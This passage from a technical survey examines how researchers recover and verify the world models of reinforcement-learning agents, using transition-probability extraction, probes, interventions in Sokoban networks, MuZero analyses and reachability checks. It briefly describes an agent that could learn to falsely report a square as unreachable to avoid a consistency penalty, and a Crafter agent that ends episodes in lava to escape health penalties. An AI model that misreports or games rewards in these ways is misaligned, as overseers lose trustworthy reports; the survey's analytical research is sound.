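| $r$ | Chance of exactly $r$ | Chance of exactly $r+1$ | Robot declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 6 successes |
| 6 | 20% | 27% | 7 successes |
| 7 | 27% | 23% | 7 successes |
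| 8 | 23% | 12% | 8 successes |

The robot switches from the higher total to the lower one at $r = 7$. For $m$ tries, totals of $r$ and $r+1$ are equally likely when the probability is $(r+1)/(m+1)$. Choosing seven over six means the probability is at least 7/11, or 0.64, and choosing seven over eight means it is at most 8/11, or 0.73. The estimate is the midpoint, 7.5/11 = 0.68. In general, if the switch comes at $r^*$, the estimate is $(r^* + 0.5)/(m+1)$.

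This version of the question comes from *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Richens and colleagues originally asked the agent to choose between "at most $k$ successes" and "more than $k$". Given that choice, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is also seven here.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place, but only within limits. With $\delta = 0.2$, the robot may declare eight successes instead of seven, because eight is 0.875 times as likely as seven. It would then switch at $r = 8$, which gives an estimate of 8.5/11, or 0.77. It can't declare nine instead of eight, because nine is only about half as likely as eight.

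These goals become enormous when written out in full, because seven of ten tries can succeed in 120 orders, and 70 of 100 can succeed in about $3 \times 10^{25}$. A simpler question joins only two sequences, and the robot chooses between ten successes in a row and $k$ failures in a row. Ten successes have a probability of $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$. Two failures are more likely, at 0.09, and three are slightly less likely, at 0.027, so the robot switches to the successes at $k = 3$. Solving $p^{10} = (1-p)^{2.5}$, where 2.5 is halfway between two and three, gives an estimate of 0.72 for $p$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, proves that questions of this kind are enough to recover every transition probability, with an error that shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$.

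The method also requires many questions. The floor plan has ten open squares and four moves, so there are 400 combinations of square, move and next square. With 100 tries per goal, a search that halves the range each time needs about seven questions for each combination, or about 2,800 in all. A maze with 625 squares and five moves has almost two million combinations, though far fewer need testing if the questioner already knows that a move can lead only to a neighbouring square.

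### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no bounds on any transition probability. An agent at B1 whose goal is to be at C1 on the next step drives east because no other move can get it there. It would do the same whether driving east worked 70% of the time or 1%. Its choices rank the actions without revealing how likely each is to work, and it can rank them correctly without knowing those probabilities. The formal proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good and any record of choices is consistent with any transition probabilities.

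Repeated tries produce a number because we compare different outcomes of the same move. The chances of seven and eight successes both depend on the move's unknown probability of success, and we can calculate the probability at which those chances are equal.

### Test agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action has at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, using ten agents for each amount and different experience for each agent. They used the questions about runs of successes and failures, with maximum depths from 10 to 600. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

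| Experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely on some goals at every level of experience and every depth, so their worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error was still low for agents with enough experience, and it fell at about the rate in the theorem as agents learned to handle deeper goals.

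According to the appendix, however, the test agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit world model from its experience and answered every question by calculating which alternative was more likely under that model. The extraction algorithm had access only to the resulting choices.

The table fits this explanation. With 500 steps of experience, asking deeper questions barely helps after depth 50, probably because the algorithm has by then recovered the agent's model almost exactly and the remaining error comes from the model itself. A rough calculation supports this. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If a result has a true probability of 0.2, its observed frequency over 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the 0.031 in the table.

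The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent that has one, but not whether a model-free network that has learned to reach goals contains a model. The theorem covers such a network only if the network can handle goals like "seven successes in ten tries". Many goal-conditioned agents, including those tested in OGBench's mazes, accept only a target state. Richens and colleagues suggest trying the method on recent agents that learn to follow arbitrary instructions in temporal logic.

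### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents are better at some goals than others, so a single failure rate $\delta$ for all goals describes them poorly. Lu and colleagues prove that the problem gets worse with depth. Suppose an agent, acting only on its current state and goal, does 5% worse than the best policy at one task. On a goal that requires repeating the task 14 times, its success rate is less than half the best policy's, since $0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$. For any $\delta$ below 1, every imperfect agent of this kind has a failure rate above $\delta$ on some sufficiently deep goal. This does not contradict the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but a questioner cannot keep increasing the depth and expect $\delta$ to stay the same.

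Lu and colleagues therefore certify each transition separately. They ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes for every possible $r$. If the agent is good to within $\delta$, each choice puts an upper or lower limit on the transition's probability. The program combines the limits and certifies the transition if the true probability falls between them. A perfect robot's limits for driving east from B1 are 0.64 and 0.73, so this transition passes. If the robot had switched at $r = 3$, its limits with $\delta = 0$ would be 0.27 and 0.36, and the transition would fail.

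For a certified transition, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \ \le\ \frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

where $\delta$ must be below 0.5. When the agent is nearly perfect, this limit shrinks in proportion to the number of tries, whereas the original general bound shrinks only with its square root.

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $m = 100$, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67% and contrast it with 5.31% for the older result. The 0.67% is the bound itself, but the 5.31% is the gap between the older bound and the error they measured. The same gap for their own bound is 0.35%, about fifteen times smaller. They also appear to have used 100 as the number of tries in one formula and as the goal depth in the other. With 100 tries in both, the older bound would average about 4%, still much looser than 0.67%.

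The new bound isn't always better, because its second term does not shrink as the number of tries grows. Neighbouring totals such as 70 and 71 successes in 100 are almost equally likely, so a slightly careless agent can choose either over a wide range of $r$. A choice between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" successes separates the alternatives faster. In Lu and colleagues' results for $\delta = 0.15$ and $n = 400$, the older bound is within 1.70 percentage points of the measured error, and the new one is within 2.49.

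The bigger limitation is that certification requires the true probability, which Lu and colleagues say could come from a simulator, recorded data or direct measurement. But someone who has the true probability doesn't need to extract an estimate from the agent. The procedure therefore serves as an audit, showing where the agent's choices fit the facts. Lu and colleagues also describe it as an audit, and they leave a version that works from behaviour alone to future work.

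Few transitions pass a strict audit. In a 20-state environment, Lu and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. At $m = 100$, 7.3% passed with $\delta = 0.01$ and 29.2% with $\delta = 0.10$. The agents also planned with an explicit model they had built from 4,000 random steps.

In a maze of 625 squares, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The experiment usefully shows how a certificate could be used, but the result is not surprising, because the agent planned its routes with its learned model and certification identifies where that model is close to the truth.

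In a further test in an Atari-based environment, the reported average error at $\delta = 0.01$ rises from 2.8% to 5.3% as $n$ goes from 10 to 100. The theorem allows an error of at most 0.76% for a certified transition at $n = 100$, so these figures must either include uncertified transitions or contain a mistake.

### Robots that gamble or cannot see

The original proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the full state. Cifuentes removes both assumptions.

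A robot that tosses a coin between two alternatives achieves on average at least half the success rate of the better one while knowing nothing about the floor. The extended theorem therefore requires $\delta$ to be below 0.5. A robot that meets this condition must choose the likelier alternative more often whenever the two probabilities differ enough, so an observer who can measure how often it makes each first move can find where the more frequent choice switches. The estimate is less precise than for a robot that does not randomise. For 100 tries, a true probability of 0.7 and $\delta = 0.2$, the error can be up to 8.1%, compared with 5.1% without randomising.

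Surprisingly, the extension to partial observability covers even a robot that cannot tell one square from another. The goals have no deadline, so a robot that has no working sensors and wanders at random will eventually have driven east from B1 ten times, and each try succeeds with probability 0.7. Random wandering is therefore as good as any other strategy for these goals, though the robot may not know when it has achieved one. The only decision that matters is the first move, and to choose it the robot only needs to calculate which total is likelier.

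This observation also applies to robots that can see. The proof relies on a skill closer to answering a multiple-choice question about a probability than to driving well. A robot might drive excellently and still choose badly between seven and eight successes, and then the extraction would return wrong numbers. The goals in the proof are fairly similar to the queries that Zakershahrak's network learns to answer, except that the robot answers by moving.

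The result for partial observability also requires goals to be defined in terms of true states. If goals refer to what the robot observes and every square looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the robot's choices can't reveal them. Cifuentes adds that penalising the robot for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

### The floor and the robot's picture of it

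Suppose the robot switches at $r = 5$ instead of 7. The formula gives 5.5/11, or 0.5. An observer who does not know the floor could explain this in several ways. Driving east might work half the time, and the robot knows it. It might work 70% of the time, but the robot learned on a wet day and believes the figure is 0.5. Or the robot might know the right figure but be bad at choosing between totals.

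Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, the same behaviour would always count as competent under some other transition function that differs from the true one by at least a certain amount. Where the agent is incompetent, an observer therefore cannot identify the environment from its choices alone, and cannot tell from the extracted numbers that the identification has failed.

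The original theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes competence in the true environment. Richens and colleagues also give a variant that recovers what the agent believes. It replaces the true probabilities in the definition of competence with those of the agent's own model $\mathcal{M}$:

$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(\psi \mid \pi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P_{\mathcal{M}}(\psi \mid \pi')$$

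The extraction algorithm and the error bound stay the same, but $\delta$ now measures how consistently the agent acts on its model, and the estimate of 0.5 correctly describes what the robot believes. However, the existence of a model, which the original theorem proved, is now an assumption.

Economists and decision theorists have long inferred beliefs from choices in a similar way. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 assigns beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality. Richens and colleagues point out that such a theorem doesn't establish whether the beliefs are true, and that one can assign beliefs even to a policy that acts at random. Their variant of the theorem needs weaker assumptions than Savage's, since the agent only has to act roughly in line with its model.

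The choices alone do not show which reading is right, because checking competence requires knowing the floor and checking consistency requires knowing the model. An observer could still run some partial checks: the robot should switch only once as $r$ increases, the recovered probabilities for each move should add up to about 1, and questions about totals should give roughly the same estimates as questions about runs. A failed check would show that something is wrong with the agent or the assumptions, but a robot that consistently believes 0.5 would pass them all even if that belief is wrong.

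### What a recovered model leaves out

The theorem limits the absolute error in each probability, so the relative error can be very large for rare events. With 100 tries, the robot prefers "no successes" to "exactly one" whenever the probability is below 1/101, or about 1%, so this choice doesn't distinguish an event with a 1 in 200 chance from an impossible one. This is a serious problem for questions about reachability, because a state counts as reachable if there is any chance of getting there, however small. It also matters for safety questions, which may be about rare accidents.

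A transition function does not always show what causes what, either. Suppose a warning light and a door lock always change together. If the robot can predict both, it can plan perfectly whether the light controls the lock or the lock controls the light. Its choices don't reveal which is true, so the recovered model can't be used to predict what would happen if someone disconnected the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

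The paper also distinguishes between having a model and using it. The theorem establishes only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics. The robot could in principle store the right first move for every goal in a table, with no component that predicts anything, and the extraction would work just as well. It could also use one part of its network to handle questions about totals and another to make deliveries, so the recovered model might not reflect how it drives day to day.

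Because the method needs only the agent's choices, an auditor can use it even when the company that owns the agent keeps its weights private. The same algorithm applies to every agent and environment that meets the conditions, whereas a tool that decodes activations has to be fitted to each network. But an agent may have learned a lot about its environment and still plan badly. In that case, decoding its activations might recover knowledge that can't be recovered from its choices.

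## What ordinary agents know, and whether they act on it

Most trained agents have no query heads, and they don't accept goals as elaborate as "seven successes in ten tries". To find out what such an agent has learned, researchers can edit its observations and see how its value estimates change, or look for facts encoded in its activations. Both methods have recovered detailed knowledge from agents trained only to collect reward, but neither shows by itself that the agent uses this knowledge when it acts.

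### Editing an observation

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies an agent that plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay healthy. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements in an episode. The reward also rises by 0.1 with each gain in health and falls by 0.1 with each loss. The researchers trained the agent for 10 billion steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, and then examined its critic.

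A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. To test whether the critic's values reflect this rule, the researchers took states in which the agent was about to collect a diamond and made four versions of each, which differed only in whether the diamond and the pickaxe were present. If they do, the version with both should have the highest value. They call this the expected ordering, and they counted how often the critic's values matched it.

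| What they edited | Expected ordering | States | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Having both is worth more than any other version | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Having both is worth more than any other version | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Plant | Ripe is worth more than unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water, thirst, health | Visible water adds most value when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 9,473 | 82.3% |
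| Cows, hunger, health | Visible cows add most value when the agent is hungry and in poor health | 9,692 | 83.2% |

A critic that ranked the versions at random would match 25% of the time for diamonds and iron and 50% for plants, so these results are far above chance. The match rates also rose during training as the agent learned to collect each item.

### What an ordering test can show

Very different critics can produce the same ordering. Suppose a critic gives a state a value of 1.0, adds 0.3 for any visible diamond, and adds 0.2 for an iron pickaxe. Its four values are 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, and the version with both comes out on top. It passes the test even though it adds just as much for a diamond that the agent has no means of collecting. A stricter test would check whether a diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe:

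$$V(\text{both}) - V(\text{pickaxe only}) \ >\ V(\text{diamond only}) - V(\text{neither})$$

The critic in the example would fail because both sides equal 0.3. The water and food tests use this kind of comparison, but the diamond and iron tests do not.

Such a simple critic is also unlikely because adding tools and materials to the agent's inventory usually lowers the value the critic assigns. Naderi and colleagues took one observation from early and one from late in each of 10,000 episodes and swapped only their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the value of both observations. The agent has no memory and each achievement gives a reward only once, so a full inventory is a good sign that few rewards remain. If a pickaxe normally lowers the value but raises it when a diamond is in view, the critic must be combining the two facts.

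The same heuristic makes the test harder to interpret, because an edit to the inventory changes both what the agent can do and the critic's estimate of the remaining reward. For example, collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, and the trained agent collects stone in practically every episode. Yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. An ordering test would count this as a failure to learn the rule, but the lower value may well be correct, since a player without a pickaxe usually has more achievements left to earn.

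The match rate therefore measures how often the critic agrees with the experimenters' expectations. A mismatch can mean that the critic is wrong or that the expectation is wrong. Experimenters must also know a rule before they can write down the ordering it implies, so the method can confirm a rule but is unlikely to reveal one that nobody thought of.

The choice of states also limits the result, because every diamond state came from the moment before a successful collection, with the agent already facing the diamond. The result applies to a diamond one action away, and we can't infer from it whether the critic can distinguish a diamond 20 steps away from one behind a wall. The edits are not perfectly neutral either, since the researchers replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine, and an unripe plant may ripen later. All the ordering results come from one training run.

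The critic does not choose the actions, which is the biggest limitation for anyone interested in the agent's behaviour. PPO uses the critic's estimates to adjust the policy during training, and afterwards the policy acts without using them. Some evidence suggests that the critic and the policy agree. In 69.0% of episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. This carries no penalty, whereas each point of health lost reduces the reward by 0.1, so lava is the better option when the expected future reward is negative. The critic's value was negative in 71.8% of the states just before the agent entered lava, and when the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped.

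This agreement is only a correlation, since the policy and the critic learned from the same rewards. The same edits could test the policy more directly. For example, someone could remove the pickaxe and see whether the agent still tries to mine the diamond.

### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score,

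$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. A probe could, for instance, try to predict from the warehouse robot's activations whether the dock is within six steps.

A probe may succeed by working out the answer itself rather than finding it in the agent's activations. If the activations still contain the whole map, a powerful enough probe could learn to find routes even if the agent never does. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and comparing it with one that receives the raw observation. These precautions do not show whether the agent uses the information, which can be present without affecting what it does. A robot's network may retain the colour of every box it sees, and a probe could read the colours accurately, but the robot might drive the same way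 if the boxes were different colours.

Researchers have examined both problems most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents in these studies use a model-free architecture called DRC. It has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move, and each layer keeps a separate set of activations for every square of the board.

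Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations for a single square and had only 160 weights, yet it did far better than probes that received the raw observation. The predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate with the extra computation.

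These probes predict what the agent will do rather than what is possible, so the researchers had to let the agent finish each puzzle to label their training examples.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, then found that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether the agent uses the information the probe detects. They trained several probes on another DRC agent and edited its activations to change each probe's prediction. The table gives each probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, and the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour to match the new prediction.

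| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box has nearly as high an F1 score as the probe for box directions, but edits based on it were about a ninth as effective. The F1 scores alone give no reason to expect such a large difference.

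### Changing a plan from the inside

Edits like these are called interventions. If the agent uses a piece of information, changing that information inside the network should change the agent's behaviour in a predictable way.

Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a longer one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. To redirect it, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested the interventions on 200 levels of each type and, as a control, repeated the tests with random weights of similar size.

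| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | With random weights | Box takes long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples shown, the interventions also changed the predicted routes across the rest of the board, so the agent seems to have formed a new plan instead of making one odd move. The controls are less reassuring than their averages suggest. Random weights redirected the agent about 30% of the time on average, but the results varied enormously between sets of weights, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. Also, only 25 levels of each type were original, and the other 175 were rotations and reflections of them. Still, a success rate of 98.8% is hard to explain unless the agent uses what the probe reads.

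In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Their 49.3% success rate for box edits underestimates the plan's influence, because some edits directed the agent to push a box into a position from which the box could never reach a target, and the agent tended not to comply. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if at least one alternative direction worked without causing an obvious dead end. Once they stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan. They suggest this happened because they had edited only one square, while the activations for the other squares still held the original route.

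*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weak effect can result from a poor intervention. The network stores its plans in a form that can be read without a probe. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Editing the channels for the agent's movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe when counted in the same lenient way. The earlier figure was low partly because the editing method was poor. The 53.2% is probably also too low, because the researchers included moments when the agent was pushing a box and these channels had no influence.

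They also tested the channels by erasing their memory from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 channels they had identified as holding plans reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differed in size, they also erased a random 37 of the plan channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The weights that connect these channels contain part of a transition model. If a box is going to move right from one square, the weights extend the plan to the next square on the right, where the box will be. At an obstacle, the network puts negative numbers in the channels, and the same weights carry them back along the route. This erases the last few steps so an alternative can develop. The researchers multiplied the weights that extend plans by 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 puzzle. They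 found similar channels and weights in four other networks.

It is unclear how much the network represents about routes it does not take. Bush and colleagues describe its method as a search that works forwards from boxes and backwards from targets and evaluates the plans it considers. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an estimate of each competing plan's quality but did not find one, though they express low confidence that the network lacks such a search. If a network refines a single plan until it works, querying it could reveal what it will do but not what would happen if it went the other way.

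The DRC architecture also makes this work unusually easy because every square has its own activations, so the researchers know where to look. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment learns to plan.

### When stated beliefs and actions disagree

In the Sokoban studies, researchers had to decode the agent's knowledge. An agent built on a language model can answer in words, so researchers can easily compare its answer with what it does next.

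Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on tasks with a hidden answer. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and at each turn the agent either lifts a cup or names its final answer. Before acting, it writes down the answers it considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The study used seven types of task for both training and testing. For testing only, it added 15 visual puzzles, in which the agent sees a large picture through a small movable window, and ten household tasks for a simulated robot.

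In the training tasks and the puzzles, the simulator can determine what the agent would have seen if each possible answer were true. It can then rule out every answer that conflicts with the observations so far and calculate exact probabilities for the rest. If cup 1 holds a green cylinder and cup 3 is empty, the red cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4, with a probability of one half each. The correct line is then "Possible: cups 2, 4". The line "Possible: cup 4" is wrong even if the cylinder turns out to be there, because the observations don't rule out cup 2.

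The prompt told the untrained models to wait until the evidence settled the question before giving a final answer. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line they had just written named several answers, they still gave a final answer between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and task.

The researchers trained the models with rewards based on the exact probabilities. With two cups left, lifting either one gets a reward of about 0 and naming either one gets about −7, whether or not the guess is correct. The reward does not depend on what the agent writes. After training, the models answered prematurely on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where their line named several possibilities. Average accuracy across the nine combinations of model and benchmark rose by 17.1 percentage points.

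Training did little to improve the beliefs themselves. The table shows how often the line named exactly the answers that the evidence allowed.

| Model | Training tasks, before | After | Visual puzzles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.8% | 60.3% | 82.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.8% | 41.0% | 77.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.4% | 45.5% | 75.7% | 70.8% |

The line became less accurate in five of the six cases, but the comparison is not quite fair because the trained models play for longer and so reach different situations. In situations that both versions reached, the trained models were less likely to narrow the list to one answer too early. They improved because they waited longer before settling on an answer. Their actions were no more informative than before, and with the same amount of evidence, their final answers were no more accurate.

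On the visual puzzles, 84% to 90% of the trained models' answers were still premature. These models now hardly ever answered while the line stating their belief named several possibilities, so most of the remaining mistakes must have come from acting on a line that wrongly named only one.

A further experiment rewarded only the belief line. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy barely changed on the training tasks (24.6%, compared with 24.5% for the untrained model) and fell from 34.0% to 19.7% on the household tasks. Teaching the model to state correct beliefs did not teach it to act on them. This is relevant to QDIN because its training also does not tie its answers to its actions, though the two systems are very different.

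Agreement between a line and an action does not prove that the line causes the action. The same model produces both from the same history, so a change in training could affect both without one causing the other. A better test would be to delete "cup 2" from the line and check whether the agent then names cup 4.

### Good values from a wrong model

An agent can also use a model for every decision and still give wrong answers from it. MuZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games and Atari video games, is the best-known example. It turns the current observation into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A learned model then predicts the next hidden state for each possible move, and MuZero searches through these predictions to choose a move. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with the real ones, but never compares a hidden state with what appears on the screen.

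Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can be wrong about states and still plan well. Planning uses a model to compute Bellman updates, which combine the next reward with the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$ if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. Any two states with the same value are interchangeable in the update formula.

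The floor plan has several such pairs. B1 and D1 are both three moves from the dock, so each is worth $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$. Suppose the robot's model predicts that driving west from C1 leads to D1, when it really leads to B1. The update is $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$ in both cases, so the error doesn't affect the value of the move. But if someone uses the model to find out where the robot will end up, they will get D1, the charging point, which is on the wrong side of the floor.

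The error does show up in longer sequences that the robot would never choose. Driving west twice from C1 leads to A1, which is worth 7.29, but in the model it leads to D1 and then back to C1, which is worth 9. The error also shows up if the robot has a second goal. B1 is two moves from the charging point and D1 is the charging point, so the two squares no longer have the same value.

Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent to the real environment, until only the true one is left. With finitely many states, identifying the true model requires as many independent functions as there are states, and policies that together cover every action. For the same reason, the world value function needed a goal for every state before its values could reveal what each action does. Training on one task constrains an agent's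 model far less.

MuZero's model falls short even of value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a follow-up to the work by Grimm and colleagues, links a version of MuZero's training objective to value equivalence, but only for the policy that collects the training data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three games and compared the model's predicted rewards for sequences of moves with the real ones. The predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead but worsened with distance. They were also less accurate for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

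The researchers then changed the search so that it no longer favoured moves suggested by the policy. In two of the games, Lunar Lander and Breakout, planning with the learned model failed completely. Normally, the policy keeps the search in situations where the model is reliable. A person who asks "What would happen if you did something else?" is asking about situations outside that range, so they would get the model's least reliable answers, even though a model is most needed for such questions.

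Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures, to see what those states contain (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024). In the board games Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed accurate for several predicted moves but were blurry after 20. They were worse in three Atari games, where small moving objects blurred or vanished. Play remained strong because the search can compensate for errors in the model, although very large searches reduced performance.

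In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even for the current screen, before the model had predicted anything. Playing Breakout well is difficult without tracking the ball, so the decoder probably missed information that the network had. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out makes little difference to an error averaged over the whole picture. As with the weak interventions in Sokoban, failing to read something out of a network is poor evidence that the network lacks it.

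Training with the decoder did little harm to the agent's play, which was somewhat better in Go, Gomoku and Ms. Pac-Man and slightly worse in Breakout and Pong. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that learning to reconstruct observations left MuZero's performance about the same and made its model more accurate. A designer who wants usable answers about states can therefore train the agent to give them with little loss in performance, at least in these games. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model can be visually accurate and still miss the details that determine reward, so accurate pictures are not enough for good decisions.

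### What would make an answer faithful

The most direct way to get a faithful answer is to compute the answer and the action from the same quantity. For example, a robot might always move to the neighbouring square with the shortest estimated distance to its goal. If its estimate for C2 is too high, the error affects both its answer about C2 and its route. MuZero comes close to this, because it searches with the same model that would be used to answer questions. But the MuZero results show that these answers need only be as accurate as the task requires, and that another component may account for much of the agent's performance. When He and colleagues removed the value network from the search in Breakout, planning with the learned model did no better than choosing actions from the policy without any search.

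QDIN's heads share an encoder, which is a much weaker connection because the reachability head can rely on features that the policy head doesn't use.

Interventions can test whether an existing agent acts on the information it represents. They provide the best evidence so far, but each one tests a single kind of information, usually in a limited set of situations. Strong edits can push activations outside the network's normal range, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that such edits can make the agent act at random. Weak edits may do nothing even when the agent uses the information. A successful intervention shows only that the agent uses a representation, not that the representation is correct.

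Designers could also penalise an agent whenever its answers and actions conflict, but the agent can remove a conflict by changing either one. If the robot has never learned to drive into column D, for example, it could avoid the penalty by learning to report, falsely, that the charging point is out of reach. Sin and colleagues prevented this by rewarding actions according to the evidence and leaving the stated beliefs alone, but their method needs a simulator that can calculate what the evidence supports.

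Post-hoc methods currently have better evidence of faithfulness than designed query heads, though the designed heads answer a wider range of questions. The Sokoban probes start from activations that the policy uses, and interventions have confirmed that some of the information they read affects behaviour. QDIN's heads are trained on computed answers, which pushes them towards correct answers about the floor even where the policy acts on something else, and Zakershahrak reports no interventions. This is a serious disadvantage for someone who wants to know why the robot turned left, but not for someone who only wants to know about the floor.

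Someone could run the Sokoban test on QDIN. At C1, the robot normally drives south through C2 and reaches the dock in two moves. If C2 were blocked, it would have to go east and around through column D, which takes four moves. A researcher could train a probe to detect blocked squares from the state encoder's features, then edit the features for C2 to make it appear blocked. The edit has to come before the network combines the state with the question, because each head receives different features after that point. The reachability head should then omit the dock from the squares reachable in two steps, and the policy head should choose east. If the reachability answer changes but the robot still drives south, the answer does not reflect the knowledge that guides the robot's actions.

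## Turning a learned answer into a verified one

An agent's answer can be accurate and faithful but still too weak to support a safety decision. Zakershahrak expects questions about reachability to enable formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a requirement in every case the requirement covers. A high score is not such a proof. Suppose an agent can reach 500 squares, and a network lists 495 of them and nothing else. Its intersection over union is 495/500, or 0.99, the same as QDIN's best result. If one of the five missing squares is at the top of a staircase, an engineer who trusts the list will leave the stairs unguarded.

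### Missing squares and extra squares

A network that lists all 500 squares and adds 5 that the agent can't reach scores 500/505, which is also 0.99. For safety, this second list is far better because it is an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If it contains no dangerous state, the agent can't reach one. An under-approximation contains only reachable states and may miss some. It can prove that the agent can reach a dangerous state, but it can't rule that out.

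A learned reachable set is usually neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, because it omits some reachable squares and includes some unreachable ones. Including squares with lower probabilities makes omissions rarer but doesn't rule them out, since a network can give a reachable square a probability close to 0. Listing every open square guarantees an over-approximation, but the list is no help because it counts every hazard on the floor as reachable.

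It is easy to check a "yes". If the network claims that the dock is within six steps and outputs a route, a program can follow the six moves with the transition function and see where they end. A "no" is a claim about every possible route, so no single run can confirm it. A program can still check it if the network lists a set $\hat{R}_h$ for each number of steps $h$. Two conditions are enough:

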